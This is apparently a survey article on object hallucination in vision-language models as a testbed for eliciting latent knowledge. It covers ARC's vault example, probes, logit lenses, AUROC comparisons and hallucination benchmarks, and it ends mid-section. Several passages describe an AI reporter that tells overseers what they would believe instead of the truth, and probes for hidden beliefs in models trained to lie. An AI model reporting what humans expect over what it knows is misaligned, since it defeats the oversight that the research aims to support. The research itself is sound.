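# Object hallucination as a testbed for eliciting latent knowledge

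## Object hallucination and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Object hallucination occurs when a VLM's answer or caption says that an object is in an image when it is not. Researchers first studied this error as a reliability problem, since a caption that mentions a nonexistent bench will mislead a blind reader. It has since attracted interest because several studies have found numbers inside these models that distinguish objects in an image from absent ones better than the models' own answers do. Such a model may hold information that it fails to report. Getting a model to report this information is an open problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

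When asked whether there is a lamp in a photograph of a dog, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM popular with researchers, answers yes even though the photograph contains no lamp. *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model gave this answer for all 39 lampless photographs in the test. The post also examines the model's internals, scoring every word in its vocabulary at the positions that hold the picture. "Lamp" scored far below the words for things that were in the photographs.

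The model also answers "yes" when there is a lamp, so its "yes" carries no information about lamps. The mundane explanation is yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, and it may well be right. Even so, the low score for "lamp" suggests that the network contained the information needed for the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

The term "object hallucination" is older than today's models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied an earlier generation of captioning systems, one of which described a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. To see where such errors came from, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this picture, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli,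 carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the language model's predictions. The image model was a separate classifier that shared the captioners' visual features, so the comparison shows what someone could extract from those features, not what the captioner itself had detected. Still, it was an early hint that hallucinations need not come from errors in visual processing.

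Better models still make this error. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each image and asked nine models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models often reported it as visible.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the ELK problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a vault. An AI guards a diamond by operating many sensors and actuators in combinations too complicated for its owners to follow. It chooses its actions by search. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to them.

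Some actions lead to a good video even though the diamond is missing. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The people watching see a diamond and approve. The predictor predicted this video correctly, and it could hardly have done so without computing that the camera would stop showing the room, so something in its computation must represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues use the term latent knowledge for facts like this, which are in the predictor but not in the video, the only thing people see.

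Christiano and colleagues propose asking the predictor instead of installing more cameras, because they would rather not depend on an endless contest with a system that searches for plans that look good. Their first attempt adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, and people can supply these only for scenes they understand. So one trains it on the easy scenes and hopes it continues to answer honestly in the hard ones.

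The trouble is that two quite different reporters do equally well on the easy scenes. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator ignores that, takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. Write z(x) for the state of the diamond in scene x as the predictor represents it, and h(x) for the answer that a human labeller gives. Training picks the reporter R with the lowest total error against the labels:

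loss(R) = sum over training scenes x of error(R(x), h(x))

The direct translator outputs z(x) and the human simulator outputs h(x). The training scenes are those that people understand, where z(x) = h(x), so both reporters get the same loss. Their outputs differ only when someone tapes a photograph over the lens. Then z(x) is "gone" and h(x) is "still there", so the human simulator repeats what the deceived human already thinks. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it copies each mistake and so gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

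Much of the 2021 report proposes ways to break this tie and describes a case in which each one fails. One is to have a human operator stage clever thefts and label them herself. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer then does badly in training, but one that draws the best conclusions available to any human does not, and it will still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands. Another is to penalise complicated reporters, which works as long as translating the predictor's model into human terms is simpler than modelling all of human reasoning. It fails once the predictor's model grows so large and strange that the translation becomes the more complicated of the two. These failures are hypothetical because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample was enough for them to reject one. The Alignment Research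 Center (ARC), where they did the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers only what it calls narrow elicitation, meaning questions about concrete things whose answer would be plain to anyone who understood the situation. "Is there a lamp in this photograph?" surely qualifies. The report doesn't formally define knowledge, and relies instead on cases in which nobody would dispute that the predictor knows. In the vault example, the argument that the predictor knows rests on its success in predicting the video. A VLM that wrongly answers "yes" has shown no such success, so any argument that it registered the lamp's absence needs other evidence, and the obvious place to look for it is inside the model.

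### From pixels to an answer

Most current large VLMs chain together a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces how a picture and a question pass through one such model, LLaVA-1.5.

1. The system crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches.
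2. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which its developers trained alongside a text encoder so that matching pictures and captions would get similar vectors. Every patch can draw on every other patch at this stage.
3. The projector, a small network, converts each of these vectors to the format that the language model accepts. The results are the visual tokens: positions in the language model's input, each carrying one patch of the image.
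4. The words of the question become vectors too, and the language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence. Each layer then updates the vector at every position.
5. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the model produces a word such as "Yes". For a longer answer it appends the word to the sequence and goes round again.

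The update in step 4 is a sum. If h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, then

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is what attention brings in from other positions and f is the result of further computation at position i alone. Attention in the language model runs one way: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

That restriction matters for anyone reading a VLM's internals. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that in most current models the visual tokens come before the question. What the model computes at those positions therefore depends only on the image, and the vectors are identical whether the question is about a lamp or a horse. A reading taken there can show that information about the picture reached the language model, but not that it was ever combined with the question, because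 that can only happen later in the sequence. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and found that the final position draws object information from the object's own visual tokens in the middle to late layers.

In the lamp test, the question came before the image, so the word "lamp" could leak into the visual tokens. It apparently did, because naming an absent object made it more readable there, though still much less readable than objects that were present.

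Information about an object also stays in the visual tokens at its location in the image. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens over an object and those right next to them (about 33 of the 576) with an average token, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in its description in about 70% of cases. It therefore makes sense to ask what information the model holds at the patch with the dog.

LLaVA-1.5 is old and small, and newer models differ from it in ways that could change where the information is located. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the vectors in the first three layers of the language model. Its training was also far more extensive.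 LLaVA's developers joined a ready-made encoder to a ready-made language model and fine-tuned on conversations about images, whereas the Qwen team trained all three components together on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens of text and visual data. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL's successor, Qwen3.5, as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, with a form of attention that needs less compute in three of every four layers. These models still have an encoder, a projector and a one-way language model, so the same kinds of reading remain possible, but experiments are needed to show whether they find the same things.

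### Reading a hidden state

A hidden state is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, so a photograph that takes up 1,000 token positions produces 32,000 hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers. Nobody can interpret these vectors just by looking at them, so researchers use two main tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a way to see what each layer of a network contributes. To build a probe for dogs, one collects hidden state vectors from, say, a thousand photographs, half of them with a dog, and fits a weight for each number in the vector so that the weighted sum is high for the dog photographs and low for the rest. If the probe also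 does well on new photographs, a linear boundary separates the hidden states of photographs with dogs from those without.

A probe of this sort is a small reporter in the ELK sense, but training it requires labels, which the owners of the vault lack. It can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Forks are often found in kitchens, so a probe for forks might detect only the kitchen. Veikherman and colleagues warn about such spurious cues, and also that a probe may fail to extract a signal that is present.

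The other instrument, the logit lens, needs no labels. It passes a hidden state from the middle of the network through the model's own output layer, the one that normally sees only the final state, and so gets a score for every word in the vocabulary. At a patch showing a dog's face, the word "dog" might come out near the top. Neo and colleagues found that visual tokens make no sense as words when they enter the language model and grow steadily more readable as they pass through its layers, although nobody trained the model to make them so. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, boiled the readings down to one number per object, which they call internal confidence:

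confidence(object) = the highest probability that the lens gives the object's word at any visual token in any layer

They computed it for 80 kinds of everyday object across 5,000 photographs, using the models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It was higher for objects in the photograph than for absent ones.

The lens relies on the middle layers writing information in the same format as the last one, though, and often they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from a text-only model in which the plain lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is one attempt to fix this. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that records how, on average over many texts, a small change at that layer shifts the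 final layer, and then applies the output layer. The lamp test used this version, but the plain lens showed the same separation, so the result does not depend on the Jacobian lens.

A harder problem is that lens readings of newer VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, often look poor. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to information spreading from the visual tokens to the text tokens. If that is right, a weak reading for "lamp" at the visual tokens might mean that the picture has no lamp, or that the information has moved to the text tokens.

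To say how well any such score separates present from absent objects, researchers mostly use the AUROC. This is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(score of a random image with the object > score of a random image without it)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If the score for "dog" is higher on the dog photograph in 95 out of 100 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.95. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), the plain logit lens achieves some separation, while a modified lens comes close to perfect separation across the layers. Lens readings that look poor can still be useful. Veikherman and colleagues trained a classifier on the lens's rankings across all layers to detect whether a model's visual tokens hold evidence for an object and for its colour, material or shape. Combined with a separate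 probe for the object, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL.

Comparing the AUROC of a model's internals with the accuracy of its answers can be misleading. Suppose a model is asked whether each of four photographs contains a lamp. Its output score for "yes" is 0.9 and 0.8 for the two with a lamp, and 0.7 and 0.6 for the two without. If it answers "yes" whenever the score is above 0.5, it will answer "yes" four times and be right half the time. Yet the score ranks both lamp photographs above the other two, so its AUROC is 1. The errors come from a badly placed cut-off, not from information lost between the picture and the answer. An internal AUROC of 0.95 alongside an answer accuracy of 50% therefore does not by itself show that a model loses information on the way to its answer. The fair comparison is between the internal AUROC and the AUROC of the output score.

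### Why hallucination might be a testbed

The perception–report gap is the difference between how well a model's internal states separate present from absent objects and how well its answers do. It raises the questions of whether the model represents the absence that it fails to report, and whether the gap is useful for testing methods for eliciting latent knowledge.

Establishing that a model knows there is no lamp is harder than the lamp example suggests. An outsider with the right instrument can infer from a low score for "lamp" that there is probably no lamp. This shows that the network contains useful information, but the model may still not know that there is no lamp. The low score could reflect a lack of evidence about lamps rather than evidence that there is none, and the model may never use the score itself.

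As for the second, hallucination seems to have two attractions. One is that anyone can check the model's answer against the photograph, and a researcher can paint out the lamp and ask again. Researchers can therefore develop an elicitation method without any labels, as they would have to where people cannot check the answer, and then use labels to see whether it worked. The vault does not allow that experiment. The other attraction is that nobody trains the error in on purpose. A researcher who teaches a model to conceal an answer may end up with a method that detects little besides the traces of that teaching. VLM developers have been trying to get rid of hallucination for years, and whatever causes it was there before anyone thought of using it as a test.

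The ease of checking answers against the photograph is also the main reason to doubt object hallucination as a testbed. A person looking at the photograph with no lamp would say that there is no lamp, and on such a picture the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer.

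## What would show that a model knows an object is absent

Suppose a model says there is a lamp in a photograph without one, while a probe on its hidden states correctly outputs "no lamp". The probe's success is weak evidence that the model knows the lamp is absent. The evidence is stronger if the signal reaches the position where the model forms its answer, if it affects or could affect what the model does, and if the probe remains accurate on new objects, images and wordings.

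### Four standards

Decodability alone is too weak because the pixels already settle whether there is a lamp. Anyone can train a good classifier on them, and nobody would say that the pixels know. An early layer that preserves most of the pixel information has the same property: a strong enough classifier attached to it could find the lamp by doing the recognition itself. Write V for whether there is a lamp, and I for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each layer depends on the image only through the layer before it, so

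I(V; pixels) ≥ I(V; layer 1) ≥ I(V; layer 2) ≥ … ≥ I(V; answer)

Processing never adds information about the lamp. It can only make the information easier to extract.

Researchers favor linear probes because they can do little recognition of their own, but even these can mislead. *MissingBench-Verified* used one on Qwen3-VL-8B to separate photographs with a removed part from the originals. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 at the first layer, before the model had much chance to work out what was missing. At the visual tokens, a probe on a box far from the removed part did as well as one on the part's own location (0.734 against 0.727). Both may have detected traces of the image editing. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that the signal emerged later in a text model that judged logical arguments. Their probe scored at most 0.60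 up to layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. A signal that builds up like this looks more like something the model computed. Still, as Veikherman and colleagues point out, nobody can directly observe whether a model has encoded the evidence. Probes are trained on labels that describe the picture rather than the model's state.

The signal must also reach the final position, where the answer forms, because information that stays in the visual tokens cannot influence the answer. *MissingBench-Verified* gives two possible explanations for why a model reports a missing part as visible. In the first, the absence never reaches the representation that produces the answer, and that representation describes the expected object. In the second, the representation does include the absence, but the final step gives more weight to prior expectations, so only this explanation resembles knowing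 something and not saying it.

The hallucination may also be in the hidden state itself. In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier text can alter a model's hidden states, so that after it writes "knife", they may encode a fork that is not in the picture. They report a probe analysis of LLaVA in support. If they are right, even an honest reporter reading those states would repeat the hallucination.

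*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses an analogy that shows why to require an effect on behavior. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing whatever he says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his views, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe may likewise extract accurate information from a model that the model does not act on. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) makes this measurable by training two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model will choose. The probes disagree when the model encodes the right answer but chooses another.

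The signal only has to affect some part of the model's behaviour, such as how confident its "yes" is, how it answers a differently worded question, or what it says after a researcher amplifies the signal. Requiring the signal to determine the answer would be too strict, because there would then be no hallucination to explain. Amplification needs a control, because a strong enough push towards "no" will make any model say "no". The push should raise the rate of "no" more on photographs without lamps than on photographs with them.

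Probes often fail on data unlike their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements, few of which contained a negation. The probes classified over 80% of a set of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. More recent probes have similar problems. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes on models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors that worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and concluded that current detectors cannot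 support confident claims about what a model believes.

Negating the question provides a simple test. Asking "Is this room free of lamps?" instead of "Is there a lamp in this room?" reverses the correct answer while the picture stays the same. A probe's output will change if it has learned "the correct answer is no", but not if it has learned "no lamp".

### Absence and missing presence

A low score for "lamp" doesn't distinguish between having no opinion about whether a room contains a lamp and being sure that it doesn't. Someone who has never entered the room is in the first state, while someone who has searched it may be in the second.

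A probe's high AUROC on the label "absent" is not evidence of a dedicated absence signal, because a presence signal could do equally well. Reversing the sign of a lamp-presence score gives a lamp-absence score with exactly the same AUROC, since both scores rank the same pairs of photographs correctly.

The order of the input limits where a model could represent an object's absence. Visual tokens that come before the question cannot attend to it, so they would have to encode the absence of countless objects in advance. They might do so for a conspicuous gap, such as a bicycle's missing wheel. But for a lamp that hasn't been mentioned yet, the model can compute "no lamp" only at the word "lamp" or later.

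Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked at those later tokens in LLaVA-1.5. They paired each image with two yes/no questions, one containing a word that fits the image, such as "meadow", and one containing a word that doesn't, such as "bed". They then recorded how strongly individual neurons responded at that word, sorted the responses into bins, and scored each neuron by how little the two sets overlapped:

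S = 1 − sum over bins k of √(p(k) · a(k))

Here p(k) and a(k) are the shares of responses to present and absent words that fall in bin k. S is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The high-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers and responded strongly to absent words, whatever the word meant.

These neurons may actively signal that an object is absent. Silencing 900 of them lowered accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from 48.0% to 41.5%, while accuracy was 48.5% after silencing 900 random neurons. However, Kim and colleagues selected the neurons using only questions that the model had answered correctly, so it is unclear whether the neurons respond in the same way when the model wrongly answers "yes". A detector built on them did reduce such errors.

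Perhaps no special signal is necessary. A person who looks at a bare desk knows that there is no lamp on it, and she hardly needs a separate mental entry for the missing lamp. She knows because she would have noticed one. By the same reasoning, a low presence score may be all that knowing an absence requires, provided that the score would have been high if there had been a lamp. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that proviso:

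odds of absence after a low score = prior odds × P(low score | absent) / P(low score | present)

Suppose the score is low for 95% of photographs without a lamp and 5% of those with one. A low score then multiplies the odds of absence by 19. If the lamps are tiny and in dark corners, the score might be low for half of the photographs that contain one, and a low score would multiply the odds by only 1.9. A model that infers absence from a low score therefore needs some indication of whether a lamp would have been visible.

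This reply seems right about what the model has to store, but some later computation must still combine the low score with the word "lamp" and make "no" more likely. Otherwise the researcher, not the model, infers the absence. LLaVA does seem to have the information it needs. In the same study, it correctly answered 88.6% of open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?", and a model that can answer "meadow" has enough information to reject "bed".

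### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a formal definition of hidden knowledge, based on how well a model can rank answers. Take a question q, its correct answers, and some plausible incorrect ones. A score S uses the model to rate each answer. Then

K(q; S) = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which S rates the correct answer higher

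and the knowledge of a fact is the average of K over all phrasings of the question. An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs. An internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of an internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin that excludes chance differences. If the internal score is a probe, its training data must not include the facts under test, since K would otherwise partly measure what the probe had learned.

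They applied this to three text models and about 1,700 questions, sampling up to 1,000 different answers to each. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate each answer ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly. The probability that the model would call each answer correct when asked ranked 5 correctly, and a linear probe ranked all 8. Over all the questions, internal scores beat the best external ones by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

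A yes/no question about a lamp has only one pair of answers, so for a photograph without a lamp, K is 1 if S scores "no" above "yes" and 0 otherwise. With the model's own probabilities as the score, the average K is the accuracy of its preferred answers, so a badly placed cut-off is again a problem. The model that answered "yes" for all four photographs in the earlier example gets an external K of 0.5, while a probe with a good cut-off gets 1. This gap doesn't count as hidden knowledge, because the definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, and the same output probability with a higher cut-off is an external score that also gets 1.

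Other pairings avoid the cut-off. One can compare the scores for "there is a lamp" between photographs with and without a lamp, which gives the AUROC and cancels any general tendency to say "yes". Or one can take a single photograph that shows a dog but no lamp and check whether "there is a dog" scores above "there is a lamp". The second pairing is closer to the original definition, which compares answers to a single question, but a model's bias toward common words could raise or lower its result regardless of the picture.

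The choice of baseline can account for most of an apparent gap between what a probe detects and what a model says. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said "yes" to all of them, but only half did. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, but the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no" already reached 0.887. Moving the cut-off for that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

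They distinguish three situations on this basis. If the output scores separate the cases, the model is miscalibrated and a new cut-off will largely correct its answers. If only the probe separates them, the knowledge is concealed and can be recovered only with access to the model's internals. If neither does, these methods have nothing to recover. Their tasks were synthetic and their models did not process images, so the gap in a VLM could be larger, but any claim of hidden knowledge about lamps has to pass the same comparison.

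Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe that classifies single statements as right or wrong may be detecting the model's uncertainty. If a VLM says "yes" whenever it is asked whether a photograph contains a lamp, it is wrong on exactly the photographs without one. A probe that detects only uncertainty could then appear to detect absence. Testing the probe on dim or cluttered photographs that do contain a lamp would help to separate the two, because the model may be uncertain about those too.

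### Conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to explain a model's success, and false ones would rarely do that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. Objects in photographs are therefore close to an ideal starting point. But accuracy can't separate truth from other properties that coincide with it in any data that people can label. One such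 property is whether a person looking at the photograph would say there is a lamp, which is what the human simulator computes.

A representation is coherent if it treats "there is a lamp" and "there is no lamp" as opposites, treats paraphrases alike, and extends to combinations such as "a lamp and a dog". Without coherence, it would be unclear which view the model holds. But coherence doesn't show that a representation tracks truth, because one that tracks "true and commonly believed" is equally coherent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions, however arbitrary, can perfectly satisfy one well-known consistency test.

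Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this matters in practice because the purpose of reading beliefs is to read them where nobody knows the answer, and a method that works only for lamps is little help there. Use requires the model to draw on the representation as one draws on a belief. Reversing the model's belief about whether a lamp is present should change its answers to both "Is there a lamp?" and "Could someone read here after dark?"

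They leave out one condition from an earlier proposal by the philosopher Harding, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. The condition is still a useful test for objects. A vase shaped like a lamp should raise a signal that really represents lamps, and should also mislead the model. A probe that relies on traces of image editing has no reason to respond to the vase.

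Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They say these critics confuse what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what the models do.

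*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises a difficulty that seems harder to answer. A state could meet all four conditions and still be what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purpose at hand without believing it, as a lawyer may do with her client's innocence. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers have to watch how a model behaves as the context changes. Herrmann and Levinstein had turned to the internals because they thought a language model's behavior offered too little evidence.

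With photographs, a researcher can easily change the evidence by blurring the image, or change the stakes by telling the model that a blind person will rely on its answer. If an internal signal changed with the evidence, while whether the model answered "yes" changed with the stakes, the signal would be the better candidate for what the model believes.

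## Behavioural tests on images with known contents

To call an answer a hallucination, a researcher has to know what is in the picture without asking the model. Researchers can have people label ordinary photographs, edit an object out of them, or send no picture at all. Wrong labels are especially harmful when looking for hidden knowledge. Suppose a photograph contains a lamp but is labelled as having none. If the model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a lamp, and a probe outputs "no lamp", the model will seem to have hidden knowledge, even though its answer is right and the probe is wrong.

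### Annotated photographs

Most of the early measurements rest on COCO, a public collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 everyday kinds of object. Rohrbach and colleagues used it to score captions with a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

A program finds the objects in each caption using a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, and it doesn't count "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the photograph's labels nor in the captions that people wrote for it. Using either source alone would produce false alarms, because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people's captions leave out much of what is in a scene. The captioning systems of 2018 hallucinated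 an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how the request is worded and how much the model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an early version of LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The requests mean much the same, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% as the average length rose from 64 to 91 words. A model can also score well by writing very little. InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words, and fewer than 4% of them contained a hallucinated object.

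Their alternative, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about one object at a time, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It has six questions for each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects are either random, the most common in the collection, or those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the random absent objects, but for 45% of those that often appear with the objects shown. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question.

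*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures yes-bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". For LLaVA on the hardest version of POPE, this is 99% minus 50%, or 49 points. One possible cause is that training data gives models little practice in saying that something isn't there. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023), Lovenia, Dai and colleagues found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing visual question-answering collections had an answer such as "none" or "nobody".

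POPE's labels are less accurate than its users assumed. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the photographs. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were too ambiguous to settle. Of those whose official answer was "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The COCO annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli, and had missed people standing behind glass.

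Label errors in POPE hardly mattered when models made as many mistakes as they did in 2023, but they matter now. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run models that inspect an image in several steps, examines 234 answers that POPE counts as wrong. The corrected labels make 137 of them right and drop 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. Anyone searching those 234 answers for hidden knowledge would mostly have been studying answers that were right or ambiguous.

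### Edited and invented pictures

If a researcher removes an object from a photograph, the original can serve as a control. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed objects from POPE photographs in several ways. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present in 99% of the originals. This fell to 94% when they blacked out the object along its exact outline, 84% when they covered it with a black box, and 34% when an image generator replaced it with something unrelated.

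The 94% is weaker evidence of hallucination than it seems, because a black shape with a dog's outline on a lawn is fair evidence of a dog, and a person might well say "yes" too. The 34% is a stronger sign of hallucination, although the surroundings still suggest the original object.

Images can also fail to show what their makers intended. In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that models would report an absent object, for example by making the stem of a banana look like the edge of a knife. When they checked the pictures with human viewers, 89% of responses agreed that the object was absent. Generating the whole picture doesn't solve the problem. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) made 800 synthetic images in which the text, time or object in question was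 supposed to be unreadable or absent, and 717 of them passed the team's own automated audit.

### 452 missing parts

*MissingBench-Verified* uses more carefully prepared images. It has 452 pairs, made from 175 real photographs. Each edited copy is missing exactly one part that the object needs to work, such as a bicycle's handlebar, a kettle's spout or an aircraft's vertical stabiliser. A generative editor removed 64% of the parts, and people using a manual eraser removed the rest.

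Three annotators looked at all 904 images in shuffled order, without knowing which were edited. They answered the same question as the models, which was whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. If at least two of them thought they saw the removed part, or found the editing conspicuous, the researchers edited the image again, which happened for 21 items. On the final set, the annotators' individual answers were right for 97.6% of the edited images and 100% of the originals, and took about four seconds each. The comparison slightly overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers used these same answers to decide which images needed another edit.

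Nine models released in 2026 answered correctly on 94.2% to 99.8% of the originals. On the edited images, their scores ranged from 39.6% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70.1% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five scored below 50%. Each model's wrong answers were more often "clearly visible" than "hard to see". All nine models missed the same 73 items and got the same 72 right. Repeating the test changed no model's score by more than four points, but individual answers were less consistent. The two runs agreed on whether the part was visible for 77% to 94% of the images, depending on the model.

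A question that names a part hints that the part is there. To remove the hint, the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see. Models leave parts off such lists for all sorts of reasons, so the score subtracts how often they omit a part that is present:

corrected detection = P(part not listed | edited image) − P(part not listed | original)

Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the removed part for 72.8% of the edited images, but it also omitted the same part for 11% of the originals, which gives a score of about 62%. The five models scored between 40% and 67%, in the same order as on the direct question. MiMo v2.6 Pro listed the removed part for about half of the edited images, although nobody had mentioned it. So agreeing with whatever the question suggests can't be the whole explanation. These models seem to expect objects to have their usual parts, such as a handlebar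 on a bicycle.

The researchers also told the models the answer through a fake object-detector report, which listed the part as "not detected" with a confidence of 0.03. The report raised the average score on edited images from 50.6% to 57.7% when it came before the question, and to 66.1% when it came after the model's answer with a request to reconsider. Kimi K2.5 rose from 45.1% to 75.0%. Even so, between 44% (Kimi K2.5) and 85% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) of each model's initial errors remained.

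Models that ignored the fake detector report may still have registered the missing parts, such as the handlebar, because it can be sensible to ignore a detector. Three real detectors, given the same images and the names of the parts, separated originals from edits with an AUROC of at most 0.64. The fake report also came only with edited images, where it was true, so it is unknown how often it would lead a model to deny a part that is present. Without that rate, the improvement could reflect either better judgement or only a greater willingness to say "not visible".

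### Discrimination and bias

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate two possible causes of hallucination. A model may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may be too ready to assert something when it is uncertain.

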